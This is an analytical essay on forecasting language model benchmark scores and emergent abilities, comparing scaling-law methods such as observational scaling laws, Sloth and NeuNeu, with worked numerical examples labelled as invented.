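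Suppose a team wants to predict how well a strong new model, Elm, will book trips online. Only weaker models have scores on this task, but Elm has scores on three standard benchmarks. The numbers are invented, and two components are enough for the example.

| | Knowledge | Word problems | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weaker models | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Elm | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
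| Elm's lead | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Weight in component 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Weight in component 2 | −0.80 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Multiplying each lead by its weight and adding the results gives Elm a first component of 0.18 + 0.256 + 0.144 = 0.58. Its second component is −0.24 + 0.192 + 0.108 = 0.06.

Suppose the curve fitted to the weaker models on trip booking is σ(6S₁ + 2S₂ − 3). An average weaker model has zero for both components, so its predicted score is σ(−3), or 5%. The best of the weaker models has a first component of 0.3 and a second of zero, which gives 23%. For Elm, the sum is 3.48 + 0.12 − 3 = 0.60, which gives 65%.

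The team predicted 65% for Elm without having seen any model score above about 23%. The prediction is also quite sensitive to the fitted weights. If the first component had a weight of 5 instead of 6, the curve would put the best weaker model at 18%, only 5 points lower, but Elm at about 50%, 15 points lower. An error that is hard to notice among the fitted models can therefore be much larger for the stronger one.

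### Accuracy, and the comparison with compute

Ruan and colleagues compared their components with training compute as predictors of performance on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. For the stronger models, the predictions had an RMSE of 6 to 11 points with the components and 11 to 35 points with compute.

The main reason seems to be that families turn compute into ability at very different rates. Within a family, the first component rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). But each family has its own line, so a single curve through families as different as Llama 2 and OPT, an earlier Meta family, is bound to fit badly. By the published lines, a Llama 2 model trained with 10²³ operations has a first component of about 0.12, while an OPT model trained with the same compute is at about −0.15. The OPT model would need more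 than 100 times as much compute to catch up, if its family's line continued that far.

Still, the comparison favours the components. The compute baseline lacks Epoch AI's correction for badly balanced models. More importantly, a stronger model's components come from its own benchmark scores, so a developer can calculate them only after training and testing the model, but can calculate its compute beforehand.

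The method is therefore best at predicting a model's score on an expensive or unusual test from its scores on cheap ones. It was tested on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that require a model to take many actions in a row, with the top tenth of models on each left out of the fit. The root-mean-square error was about 1.5 points for GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and the error for GPT-4 on AgentBoard was about 6 points. These results are very good, but they cover only three predictions about two models.

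Ruan and colleagues also predicted how much a prompting technique would help stronger models. To put all families on one scale, they converted each model's components into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. On the published curves for GSM8K, a model at the level of 10²³ Llama 2 operations scores 7% when it answers directly and 19% with chain-of-thought prompting. At 10²⁴ operations, the scores are 18% and 64%. The gain from the technique grows from 12 points to 46, which someone who had tried it only on small models might not expect. They report that stronger models followed the curves and that predictions from compute were less reliable.

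The researchers published their curves in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 newer models. The largest, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, is almost 60 times the size of the model at the cut-off. The curves predicted the newer models' performance on the emergent tasks well, so it is unlikely that they had just been tuned to the existing models. Here too, the predictions used the newer models' scores on the standard benchmarks.

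A carefully chosen set of 12 models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, so the creators of a new test don't have to run it on every model. But the components are sums of benchmark scores, which can't exceed 100%. Once several models get nearly full marks on the standard benchmarks, their components are nearly equal even if their abilities differ, and researchers have to replace the benchmarks with harder ones. Ruan and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't correct for contamination, which could raise a model's components without making it better at a new task.

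### What the components mean

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) objects to interpreting the components as abilities such as "reasoning". Construct validity is a term from psychology for whether a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure, for example whether a questionnaire meant to measure openness does so.

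Kearns has two objections to principal component analysis. First, model size affects nearly every score, so the component that explains most of the variation may simply be a proxy for size. Second, the method does not account for measurement error. If confusing instructions lower the scores on one benchmark, the components include that effect as if it were part of the models' ability.

The thesis proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size influences a few hidden capabilities, those capabilities influence its test scores, and each test has its own error term. Kearns tested it on 4,395 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, using their scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-bench Hard. In each round, Kearns withheld one subtask and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, then fitted a line to the weakest 80% of the models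 on the withheld subtask and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%.

| Predictor | Mean squared error, weaker models | Mean squared error, stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns's capabilities | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

These errors are on a stretched scale similar to the logit, so they don't translate into points. The advantage over principal components is not statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from a single subtask about when a person could have gone somewhere. The leaderboard also contains many variants of the same few designs, so the strongest fifth of models must have many close variants among the rest.

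The thesis's own figures count against the stronger version of its claim about size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the same scores, size explained only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. Principal components also predicted the withheld subtasks far better than size did, which would be impossible if they contained only information about size. After Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

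The objection to naming the components after abilities is more convincing than the objection to using them for prediction. A component can predict well even if it mixes model size, several abilities and the quirks of eight benchmarks. But such a component isn't evidence that a model has something called reasoning ability, and it may stop predicting well when developers change how they train models.

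### Sharing information across families

In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) aim to predict a model's performance before anyone trains it, while accounting for the model's family. They note that earlier methods do only one of these.

| Method | What it uses about the stronger model | Works before training |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's S-curve | Planned size and amount of text | Yes |
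| Observational scaling law | Its scores on standard benchmarks | No |
| Sloth | Planned size and amount of text, and scores of a smaller model in the family | Yes |

Sloth, short for Skills Scaling Laws, assumes that a few hidden skills determine all the benchmark scores. For a model with *s* parameters and *t* tokens of training text, the level of skill *k* is:

skill = α + β₁ · log s + β₂ · log t + β₃ · log s · log t

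The three β values differ between skills but are the same for every family. Only α depends on the family, and it captures differences in training efficiency, such as those due to data quality. A weighted sum of the skills then goes through a logistic curve, or a similar rising curve learned from the data, to give each benchmark score.

Because only α is specific to a family, one small model is enough to estimate it. If the smallest model in a hypothetical Birch family has a reasoning skill 0.4 units higher than expected for its size and training text, Sloth adds 0.4 to the predicted reasoning skill of every larger Birch model. Sharing the other parameters across families also leaves fewer values to estimate. With 30 families, 12 benchmarks and three skills, Sloth has 159, while a version of the compute curve with a separate starting level for each family and benchmark has 396.

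The last term in the formula multiplies the two logarithms, so the benefit of extra parameters can grow with the amount of training text. It is meant to reconcile shared slopes with the finding that Llama 2 gains far more from extra compute than OPT does. Maia Polo and colleagues noticed that extra parameters hardly help the Pythia models, which were trained on little text, but greatly help Qwen2, which was trained on much more. They say this pattern often holds, with exceptions.

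The main test of Sloth withheld every model of a family except the smallest and predicted the larger models' scores on 12 leaderboard benchmarks. Sloth often had a lower error than the alternatives, including a version of the components method adapted to use compute. It matched or beat a model that gave each benchmark its own curve, which supports the idea that a few skills are enough. The results were similar when two small models of the family were available.

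The test requires extrapolation only for the withheld family. The training data still included large models from other families, so most of the predictions lie within the range of sizes and scores already on record. The test resembles withholding the largest GPT-3 model while keeping PaLM, and it is weaker evidence of how well the method would predict a model larger than all others.

Sloth can also help predict scores on a task for which few models have been scored. In one experiment, the researchers predicted the skills of Llama 3 70B from its size and training text, without using its scores. They then used other models' HumanEval results to turn those skills into a coding score. They describe the accuracy as decent. Errors can build up, because any mistake in the predicted skills carries over into the final score.

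The fitted skill behind mathematics and logic puzzles depended mainly on model size, while the one behind common-sense tests depended on both size and the amount of training text. This suggests that two models with equal compute could have different strengths, which a single compute curve can't represent. But the names of the skills are no more reliable than those of the components. When three skills were fitted, one clearly matched a test of following instructions, but that interpretation no longer worked with four.

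Maia Polo and colleagues say Sloth's main limitation is that it needs at least one model from the family. They also warn that the learned version of the final curve may be inaccurate for a model very different from those in the training data.

### How often a simple curve fits

All of these methods assume that scores rise along a smooth curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this is true in data that Samir Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024. Gadre's group had trained many models on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. For each task, the question was whether the scores follow a formula of this kind:

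y = a · e^(cx) + b

The task score is y, and x measures the model's error in predicting a validation text (a sample set aside for testing). Plotting y against e^(cx) should give a straight line. The plot was close to straight for only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, were too noisy, showed no trend, or jumped.

The 39% figure measures how well a curve fits scores that are already known. Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks using every model's results, rather than holding out the stronger models and trying to predict their scores. A curve that fits the known scores closely may still mispredict the next model. A prediction can also be accurate when the fit is poor. If every model scores near chance on a task, there is no trend to fit, but predicting that the next model will score at chance may be accurate to within a few points.

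The 39% figure also applies only to this formula. A jump that follows an S-curve counts as irregular here, although Epoch AI's method could in principle describe it. The figure is therefore consistent with the finding that more than half of single tasks were predictable to within 10%.

The sensitivity to small choices may matter more in practice. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to an everyday scene, models trained on the text collections C4 and RedPajama followed the same curve when C4 was the validation text. With a sample of 100 programming languages as the validation text instead, C4 looked much better for training. On CoQA, which tests question answering within a conversation, the same switch reversed which collection looked better. The models and their task scores were identical in both cases.

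Lourie and colleagues then compared Gadre's results with another group's on the 10 tasks that both had used. Three of them showed clearly different trends:

- CommonsenseQA gave a clean curve in one study and an irregular one in the other. Gadre's group had used fewer answer options.
- MMLU improved in both, but the shape and the amount of noise differed.
- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models were too similar in quality. A trend appeared in the other, which covered a wider range.

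A finding of "no trend", like the label "emergent", can depend on the choice of models. A developer can't assume that a published curve applies to a model with different training text or to a test with a different format. Both studies used models that are small by current standards, and Lourie and colleagues note that the two studies may share biases.

### Learning the curves from data

Three of the same researchers and two colleagues have since tried to do without a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network that learns from thousands of real curves how scores tend to develop during training.

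The predictor, a neural network called NeuNeu, learned from 144 training runs, covering six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 collections of text. Each run saved copies of its model during training, and the copies' scores on 66 tasks produced 9,504 curves, one for each run and task. To make a prediction, NeuNeu takes the scores so far, the amount of compute between them and the amount of further training. It also takes the probability that the model gave to each of 256,000 pieces of a validation text. The usual loss averages these into one number, so a model that is mediocre on all kinds of text can have the same loss as one that is excellent on some and poor on others.

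In the tests, the network used the results from the first 20% of a new training run to predict the scores for the remaining 80%. The table shows the average error in points, and its last column shows the error from guessing each task's average score in the training data. I have omitted most of the individual tasks.

| Task | NeuNeu | Logistic law | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 66 tasks | 1.99 | 3.56 | 4.1 |
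| HellaSwag | 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 1.9 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| BoolQ | 5.3 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| MMLU | 2.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

NeuNeu's average error is 44% lower than the logistic law's, but the two methods used different information. The logistic law used the run's true loss at every later point, which a real forecaster would have to estimate. NeuNeu used no future information, but it used the run's task scores from the first fifth of training, which the logistic law did not. Hu and colleagues found that about 90% of the improvement remained when they gave the network only those early scores, without any information about the validation text.

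LC-PFN, an older network for extending learning curves of any kind, used the same early scores and was only about as accurate as the logistic law, so early scores alone don't explain the result. But the baselines don't include the simplest prediction from early scores, which is that a score will stay where it was after the first fifth. That prediction could be hard to beat on tasks where scores barely change.

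Scores seem to move little on most of these tasks. The overall averages match the figures for single tasks only if MMLU counts 57 times, once for each of its subjects, and the other nine tasks count once. Guessing the average score gives an error of just 3.9 points on MMLU, and the logistic law reduces this by 0.3. On the other nine tasks, NeuNeu's error averages 1.8 points and the logistic law's 3.6, so NeuNeu's advantage isn't due to MMLU.

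NeuNeu also gives a range for each prediction. The ranges meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%. Hu and colleagues also used the first fifth of each of two training runs to predict which would finish with the higher score on a task. NeuNeu was right 76.6% of the time and the logistic law 63.7%. A developer could use such a forecast to decide which of two runs to stop early.

### How far beyond the training data the tests reach

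The easier tests used new random seeds or a new collection of training text, with models of the same sizes as before. The harder tests used two model families that were not in NeuNeu's training data, Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid. Pythia's largest model has 12 billion parameters, 12 times as many as the largest model in the training data. OLMo-Hybrid has 7 billion parameters and a different architecture. NeuNeu remained the most accurate method on both families, while the logistic law's error was about four times as high as on new seeds. This is good evidence that NeuNeu learned something general about how training progresses.

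But each prediction started from scores that the larger model had already achieved. Going from 20% to 100% of a run is a fivefold increase in compute, compared with tenfold in Epoch AI's test. The method only partly predicts the jump to a larger model, because someone must first run a fifth of that model's training.

The test on new tasks is also less demanding than it sounds. Hu and colleagues withheld 13 of the 66 tasks at random and found slightly lower error on them than on the rest. But 57 of the 66 tasks are MMLU subjects, so a random 13 would include about 11 of them and leave about 46 similar subjects in the training data. The network also received early scores on each withheld task from the run it was predicting. All 66 tasks are multiple choice, and the researchers say that tasks where a model writes its own answer may behave differently.

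The largest test model has only about a fifteenth as many parameters as GPT-3, released in 2020. The method depends on developers releasing copies of their models saved throughout training, and Hu and colleagues expect it to improve as more developers do so. Its accuracy on much larger models will remain unknown until such copies are available for them.

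## Whether emergent tasks are harder to predict: direct comparisons

In the BIG-bench study, emergent tasks were only slightly harder to predict than other tasks. On the random split, the neural network reached an R² of 0.94 on the tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent and 0.95 on the rest. Ye and colleagues concluded that emergent abilities are harder to predict in general, though not entirely unpredictable. These scores are weak evidence for either claim. The network's training data usually included other records that showed the jump, and R² values for different groups of tasks aren't directly comparable.

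### An emergent task among the easiest

Ye and colleagues also calculated R² for each task separately. The five most predictable tasks included questions about facts from Wikidata and simple grammatical changes, such as forming plurals, which is unsurprising because scores on both rise steadily with model size. They also included modified arithmetic, in which a model has to work out an altered rule from examples, such as adding two numbers and then adding one more. This task has high breakthroughness, and Wei and colleagues had labelled it emergent.

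The researchers suggest that the network learned about the jump from similar records, such as those of other models or of the same model with a different number of worked examples. They expect emergence to remain hard to predict from only a task's description or the text of its questions.

Modified arithmetic's ranking may also be partly due to the choice of measure, since R² favours tasks whose scores range widely. It favours steadily improving tasks for the same reason.

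### What the two R² values mean in points

A predictor with an RMSE of 0.05 on each of two groups of tasks can still have a different R² on each, because R² also depends on the variance of the true scores.

| | RMSE | Variance of true scores | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with widely varying scores | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1 − 0.0025/0.04 = 0.94 |
| Group with similar scores | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 − 0.0025/0.01 = 0.75 |

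The predictions are equally accurate in points, although one R² looks excellent and the other mediocre. Doing the same calculation in reverse shows how little we can learn from the R² values of 0.94 for emergent tasks and 0.95 for the others. The squared error is 6% of the variance for emergent tasks and 5% for the others, but Ye and colleagues don't give the variance for each group. Across the whole archive it is about 0.05. Here are three possibilities.

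| Variance, emergent tasks | Variance, other tasks | RMSE, emergent tasks | RMSE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 5.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 0.07 | 0.04 | 6.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 4.2 points | 5.5 points |

The error on emergent tasks could therefore be almost 50% larger than on other tasks, or it could be smaller. Rounding makes the comparison even less certain, because the unrounded values could be nearly equal or as far apart as 0.935 and 0.955.

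A high R² can also coexist with large errors on the results that matter most. In an invented example, 45 of 50 models score 3% on an emergent task and the five largest score 70%. The predictor misses each low score by 1 point and predicts 55% for the five high ones, an error of 15 points. The average squared error is (45 × 0.0001 + 5 × 0.0225)/50, or 0.0023, and the variance is 0.040. This gives an RMSE of 4.8 points and an R² of 0.94, the same as in the BIG-bench study. The RMSE is this low because 45 of the 50 errors are small, while the error on each of the five largest models is about three times the RMSE.

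A predictor with no information about the jump would still have a low R². If it predicted 3% for all 50 models, for example, R² would be about −0.1. The R² of 0.94 is therefore good evidence that the network had information about most of the jumps, but it doesn't show how accurately the network placed them.

### Labels based on the same results

Wei and colleagues labeled tasks emergent based on the score curves of models that had already been tested, including GPT-3 and PaLM. Ye and colleagues then predicted scores from an archive that contained both model families. A task could get the label only if some model's score had already jumped, so the archive almost always contained a jump that the prediction model could learn from.

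This also affects the group of other tasks, which includes dozens on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. Those tasks are very easy to predict within the archive, because a prediction of chance-level performance is nearly always close. The comparison is therefore between tasks on which performance had jumped by 2022 and a mix of tasks on which it improved steadily, stayed flat or changed irregularly.

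Of the 67 tasks labelled emergent, 42 got that label only because of PaLM's results. Before PaLM's release, their curves looked the same as those of the tasks that stayed flat, so a forecaster could not have told the two groups apart. They could only have tried to predict which of the tasks still at chance would improve next, and the BIG-bench comparison doesn't test that.

The experiment that withheld PaLM's largest model comes closer to a direct comparison. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model had already beaten chance on 14 of the 42 tasks, so the withheld model was apparently the first to do so on about 28. Ye and colleagues connect the poor predictions for the withheld model, which had an RMSE of 27 points, to the difficulty of predicting emergent abilities, but they report only one error for all tasks together.

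A rough calculation suggests that emergence can't explain all of the error. The 28 tasks are about 13% of the 210 that Wei and colleagues sorted. If they make up the same share of the withheld results, and the error on everything else was only 6 points, they would need a typical error of 73 points to bring the overall error to 27, and few scores jump that far. Even if the excess error were spread evenly across all 67 emergent tasks, their typical error would have to be 47 points. The network must have predicted many ordinary tasks badly too, which fits the finding that a different choice of settings removed much of the error. Anyone could calculate the errors on emergent and ordinary tasks separately from the public records.

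The other irregular curves that Lourie and colleagues found can be just as hard to extend as a sudden jump.

### A jump predicted with and without another family's record

An invented example with a single task illustrates how much another model family's results can help. The predictor has to estimate how well the largest Birch model unscrambles words.

| Family | 2 billion parameters | 20 billion | 200 billion |
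|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Birch | 0.01 | 0.03 | ? |

If the predictor has only Birch's row, the obvious guess is that the score will rise by another 2 points, to 0.05. Adding Alder's row shows that the two families had scored about the same before Alder's score jumped, so the predictor might guess 0.70 instead. If Birch's true score is 0.64, the error is 59 points without Alder's results and 6 points with them. Birch's curve is equally abrupt in both cases, so the errors differ only because the available records do.

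But Birch might need a larger model than Alder before its score jumps. If Birch's true score is 0.05, the guess from its own row is exactly right, and the guess based on Alder is 65 points too high. Copying Alder gives a lower average absolute error only if Birch jumps at the same model size as Alder more than about 55% of the time.

Real model families differ enough to make this a serious risk. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication rose sharply at 2 × 10²² training operations and 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters, about five times as many of each. A prediction based only on GPT-3's curve would have placed LaMDA's jump too early, but it would still have been much more accurate than a prediction of no jump.

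### False predictions of emergence

Several of the network's worst predictions on BIG-bench were jumps that did not happen. Ye and colleagues trained the network to minimize squared error, and the best prediction by that standard is the average of the possible outcomes, so the network is likely to predict an in-between score when a jump is uncertain. If Birch has a 60% chance of reaching 0.64 and a 40% chance of staying at 0.05, the best prediction is about 0.40, which is 24 points too low if Birch jumps and 35 too high if it doesn't. Birch will almost certainly not have the moderate ability predicted, and a useful warning would give the probability of a jump instead.

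Testing such warnings requires counting how many sharp improvements they miss and how many of the warnings are false. Suppose 100 tasks are at chance, a predictor issues warnings for 50 of them, and the next model improves sharply on 40, including 30 with a warning. The predictor has caught 75% of the improvements, and 40% of its warnings were false. R² and RMSE don't separate missed improvements from false warnings, and the BIG-bench study doesn't count either.

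*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) measures false alarms, but its forecasts come from monitoring small networks during training, not from past scores. In 466 training runs, warnings based on a single signal failed because some runs looked as if they were about to jump but never did. Extra information reduced the false alarms but became unreliable when the researchers changed the training conditions that determine when the jump comes.

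### Whether past gains predict future gains

In DeepMind's models, a task's recent gains didn't predict its next gains, so they wouldn't have helped a forecaster who lacked records from other model families. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, the 2022 post that compared successive gains of PaLM, also compared each task's gain from a small Gopher model to the 7-billion-parameter one with its gain from there to the 280-billion-parameter one. The correlation was about zero, both on BIG-bench and on the subjects of MMLU. Gains up to the largest Gopher model didn't predict the further gains of Chinchilla either.

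The author had expected earlier and later gains to be related. If some tasks are easier to learn than others, tasks with large gains should keep improving quickly, which would produce a positive correlation. Noise should produce a negative one through regression to the mean. The two effects could cancel out, but it seemed unlikely that they would every time.

The arithmetic behind this is short. Let *g₁* be the gain from the small to the medium model and *g₂* the gain from the medium to the large one. If each measured score is a true score plus independent noise, then:

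Cov(g₁, g₂) = Cov(true g₁, true g₂) − Var(noise in the medium score)

The minus sign appears because the medium model's score is added in the first gain and subtracted in the second. If there are no true differences in gains and all three scores are equally noisy, the correlation is −0.5. The post found something close to this for the smallest Gopher models, whose successive gains were negatively correlated.

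For the jump to 280 billion parameters, however, noise can produce a correlation near zero without any cancelling. Some MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions. With four options per question, a model that guesses will typically land about 4 points above or below 25% on such a test. Suppose that the two smaller models are both guessing, so that the whole first gain is noise, while the true second gains vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. The expected correlation is then:

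−4² / (√(4² + 4²) × √(20² + 4² + 4²)) = −16 / (5.7 × 20.8) = −0.14

A correlation of −0.14 would mean that the first gain explains only 2% of the variation in the second. With 57 subjects, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.13, so −0.14 would be hard to tell from zero on a graph. Noise could therefore still be the reason the first gain predicts so little, even though there is no clear negative correlation.

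In the comments, one reader pointed out that the smaller models scored at about chance level on MMLU, so the differences between their scores were mostly meaningless. Another found that the scores of three smaller models explained only 8% of the variation in the largest model's MMLU scores, then noticed that the smaller models were close to guessing. In reply to a similar objection, the author showed that the average scores of Gopher's 400-million and 7-billion-parameter models differed significantly. But this doesn't show that the differences between tasks, which the correlation depends on, were real.

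Other objections concerned the percentage scale and its limits. The author repeated the Gopher comparison using logits, adjusting for chance level on MMLU, and still found no correlation. Ceiling effects could also hide a pattern, since a task that has already jumped to 95% has no room for a second jump. If half the tasks gained 60 points in the first step and the other half gained 60 points in the second, with no other gains, the correlation would be −1 even without noise. The author thought ceilings were unimportant here because few scores were above 90% and averages were between 25% and 75%.

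Another reader argued that the sixty tasks aren't independent tests of whether progress is predictable, because all the points on one graph come from the same few models, and those models would score somewhat differently if they were trained again.

The most useful reply for emergent tasks is based on the assumption that each task follows an S-curve, so a model is either guessing, improving quickly or on the upper plateau. One commenter listed the ten ways three successive models can pass through these stages. The gain from the first model to the second is clearly related to the gain from the second to the third only if the middle model is in the improving stage, which happens in four of the ten. If the rise is so steep that two successive models rarely both fall within it, only one of those four cases remains common, and we would expect a correlation near zero.

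This argument shows that orderly curves can produce irregular gains, but counting the cases doesn't give a correlation, because some cases are far more common than others. Pooling tasks that jump early with tasks that jump late can also produce a negative correlation, even if neither group has one by itself. The commenter also recognized that more models at intermediate sizes would make the pattern easier to see. The post shows that a task's last gain poorly predicts its next one when models are 9 or 40 times apart in size. It didn't analyze emergent tasks separately, so it doesn't show that their gains are harder to predict.

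### Emergent tasks predicted from weaker models

Ruan and colleagues' study of observational scaling laws included the intermediate models that the 2022 post lacked. They could plot dozens of models on each task instead of three to five, and scores on the four tasks in their main test followed smooth S-curves.

Two of the tasks were unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The other two, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication, used the lower compute cut-off. Whether these tests count as predicting emergence depends on where the cut-off lay on each curve. We can work this out from the published formulas, which express ability as equivalent Llama 2 compute. The second column below gives the predicted score of a Llama 2 model trained with exactly the cut-off compute, and the third shows how many times more compute such a model would need to reach 50%.

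| Task | Score at the cut-off | Extra compute to reach 50% | RMSE with components | RMSE with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 9% | 14 times | 6 points | 11 points |
| Persian questions | 2% | 51 times | 6 points | 14 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 16% | 2 times | 11 points | 25 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 18% | 5 times | 10 points | 35 points |

On subtraction and multiplication, the fitted models already scored above chance, so the curve only had to predict how fast scores would keep rising. Models that use compute more efficiently than Llama 2 were probably further up the curve, since the cut-off was based on compute. The fitting errors also suggest that the models were above chance. The curve missed their scores by 8 points on subtraction and 5 on multiplication, which would be unlikely if they all scored near zero. On the other two tasks,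 it missed by about 1 point.

Persian question answering is the strongest success. The curve predicted the stronger models' scores with an error of 6 points, even though the weaker models were barely above chance. But the stronger models' scores on this task stay below about 60%, and many are far lower, so 6 points is a larger share of the range than it is for unscrambling words. Ruan and colleagues describe the result as a forecast from models slightly above chance, and the S-curve depends on that slight rise.

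Ruan and colleagues also tested three more tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. For two-digit and three-digit addition, the components again predicted performance better than compute or model size did. The third task was to rewrite text from the International Phonetic Alphabet in ordinary spelling, and there the predicted curve didn't match the true trend. Ruan and colleagues suspect that their standard benchmarks don't measure the skills this task needs, though they still consider the forecast reasonable. Five of the seven tasks involve arithmetic or rearranging letters, so the results give little idea of how the method would do on the rest of the 67.

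The choice of cut-off could have favoured the method, so they varied it until the withheld group shrank from 60% of the models to 5%. They ranked models by compute in one version and by score on the task in another. Ranking by score is the harder test because it removes every model that has already done well from the fitted group. Across all cut-offs, predictions from the components had a much lower total error than those from compute or model size in seven of the eight combinations of task and ranking. Predictions from the components reached low errors at an earlier cut-off than those from compute, but still only when the fitted group included strong enough models.

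Ruan and colleagues applied the same requirement in a further test on newer and harder benchmarks, including only those on which some open models already scored clearly above chance. This ruled out MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, and IFEval, a test of following instructions. They also raised the cut-off so that more of the fitted models had meaningful scores. The forecasts on the remaining benchmarks were reasonable and better than those from compute, but the test left out benchmarks with no sign of progress yet, where a warning would be most valuable.

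An error of 6 to 11 points shows that some emergent tasks are predictable once the first models have begun to improve. But none of these experiments included a matched set of steadily improving tasks with the same models withheld, so they can't show whether emergent tasks are harder to predict.

Larger collections of models raise doubts about how common sharp jumps are on today's benchmarks. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 12 benchmarks using two sets of leaderboard results, one from 1,186 models and one from 4,569, and found no sudden transition with model size on any of them. The curves were continuous but often wavy, and beyond a certain size (about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones) further gains became unpredictable. But averaging over thousands of models can hide real jumps. If one model family jumps at 20 billion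 parameters and another at 100 billion, the average of many such families rises gradually even though each one improves suddenly. A smooth average curve can therefore be a poor guide to the next model in a particular family, even when it describes the typical model of that size well.

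## Experiments that look for a signal below the threshold

Ruan and colleagues could predict performance on emergent tasks from weaker models because a few of those models already scored above chance. Prediction is much harder when every existing model still scores near chance. Models that all score zero can differ greatly in ability, because a short test can't measure small probabilities of success.

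| True accuracy | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 37% |

On a 100-question test, a model family's underlying accuracy could improve a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, and its score might only go from zero to one right answer. A family that hadn't improved would score almost the same. Small gains are also hard to detect on multiple-choice tests. With four options, a model that can solve 1% of the questions and guesses the rest averages less than a percentage point above chance, a difference easily hidden by random variation in the guesses.

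Several groups have therefore looked for another measurement that changes in weak models while their test scores stay flat. They must then extrapolate that measurement to a stronger model and convert it into a score on the original test, and the conversion has caused much of the difficulty.

### Exact scoring and sudden jumps

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that most jumps come from the scoring rule. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token of an answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent of each other, it gets a whole answer of *L* tokens right with probability *p*ᴸ. For an answer of ten tokens:

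| Probability of getting each token right | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Between the first two rows, the model goes from five mistakes per answer to one, while its score goes from almost nothing to 35%. To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token follows a scaling law, (*N*/*c*)^α, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a constant and α is negative. Then:

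- *p* = e^(−(*N*/*c*)^α)
- exact-match score = *p*ᴸ
- wrong tokens per answer = *L*(1 − *p*)

The number of wrong tokens falls gradually as *N* grows, but the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply, especially for long answers.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the same answers were regraded by edit distance, which counts how many tokens would have to change to make an answer right, the jumps became gradual improvements. With many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Exact-match scores also fell with the length of the answer, roughly as they would if the model had the same independent chance of getting each token right.

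On BIG-bench, more than 92% of the jumps that researchers had labelled by hand appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grading. That percentage doesn't show that the metrics caused the jumps, since many tasks may use those two metrics. Regrading is better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped and switched to the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. But Berti and colleagues point out that the comparison covered only three tasks, one of which had shown no jump under the original metric either.

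Edit distance requires only the text of a model's answers, while the Brier score requires the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. Schaeffer and colleagues applied both metrics to models whose scores were already public, so they explained past jumps in scores rather than forecasting a new one.

A forecaster could extrapolate *p* to a larger model and raise it to the power *L*, but small errors in *p* become large errors in the score. If the forecast for *p* is 0.90 and the true value is 0.95, the formula gives a score of about 35% on a ten-token answer instead of about 60%. The formula also assumes that token errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. Suppose a model gets every token right in 90% of its ten-token answers and every token wrong in the rest. Its per-token accuracy is 90%, so the formula predicts an exact-match score of about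 35%, but the actual score is 90%.

### Jumps that remain under finer metrics

A metric that gives partial credit may not measure what matters. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted some of the accuracies on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10% to 100% looks no larger than one from 1% to 10%. On a linear axis, GPT-3's accuracy still jumps from below 10% to nearly 100% on the longer answers.

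This objection matters more for whether the jump is abrupt than for whether anyone can predict it. If scores rise steadily from 0.01% to 0.1% to 1%, a forecaster with enough test questions can extend the trend, even if the next increase looks sudden on a graph with a linear scale.

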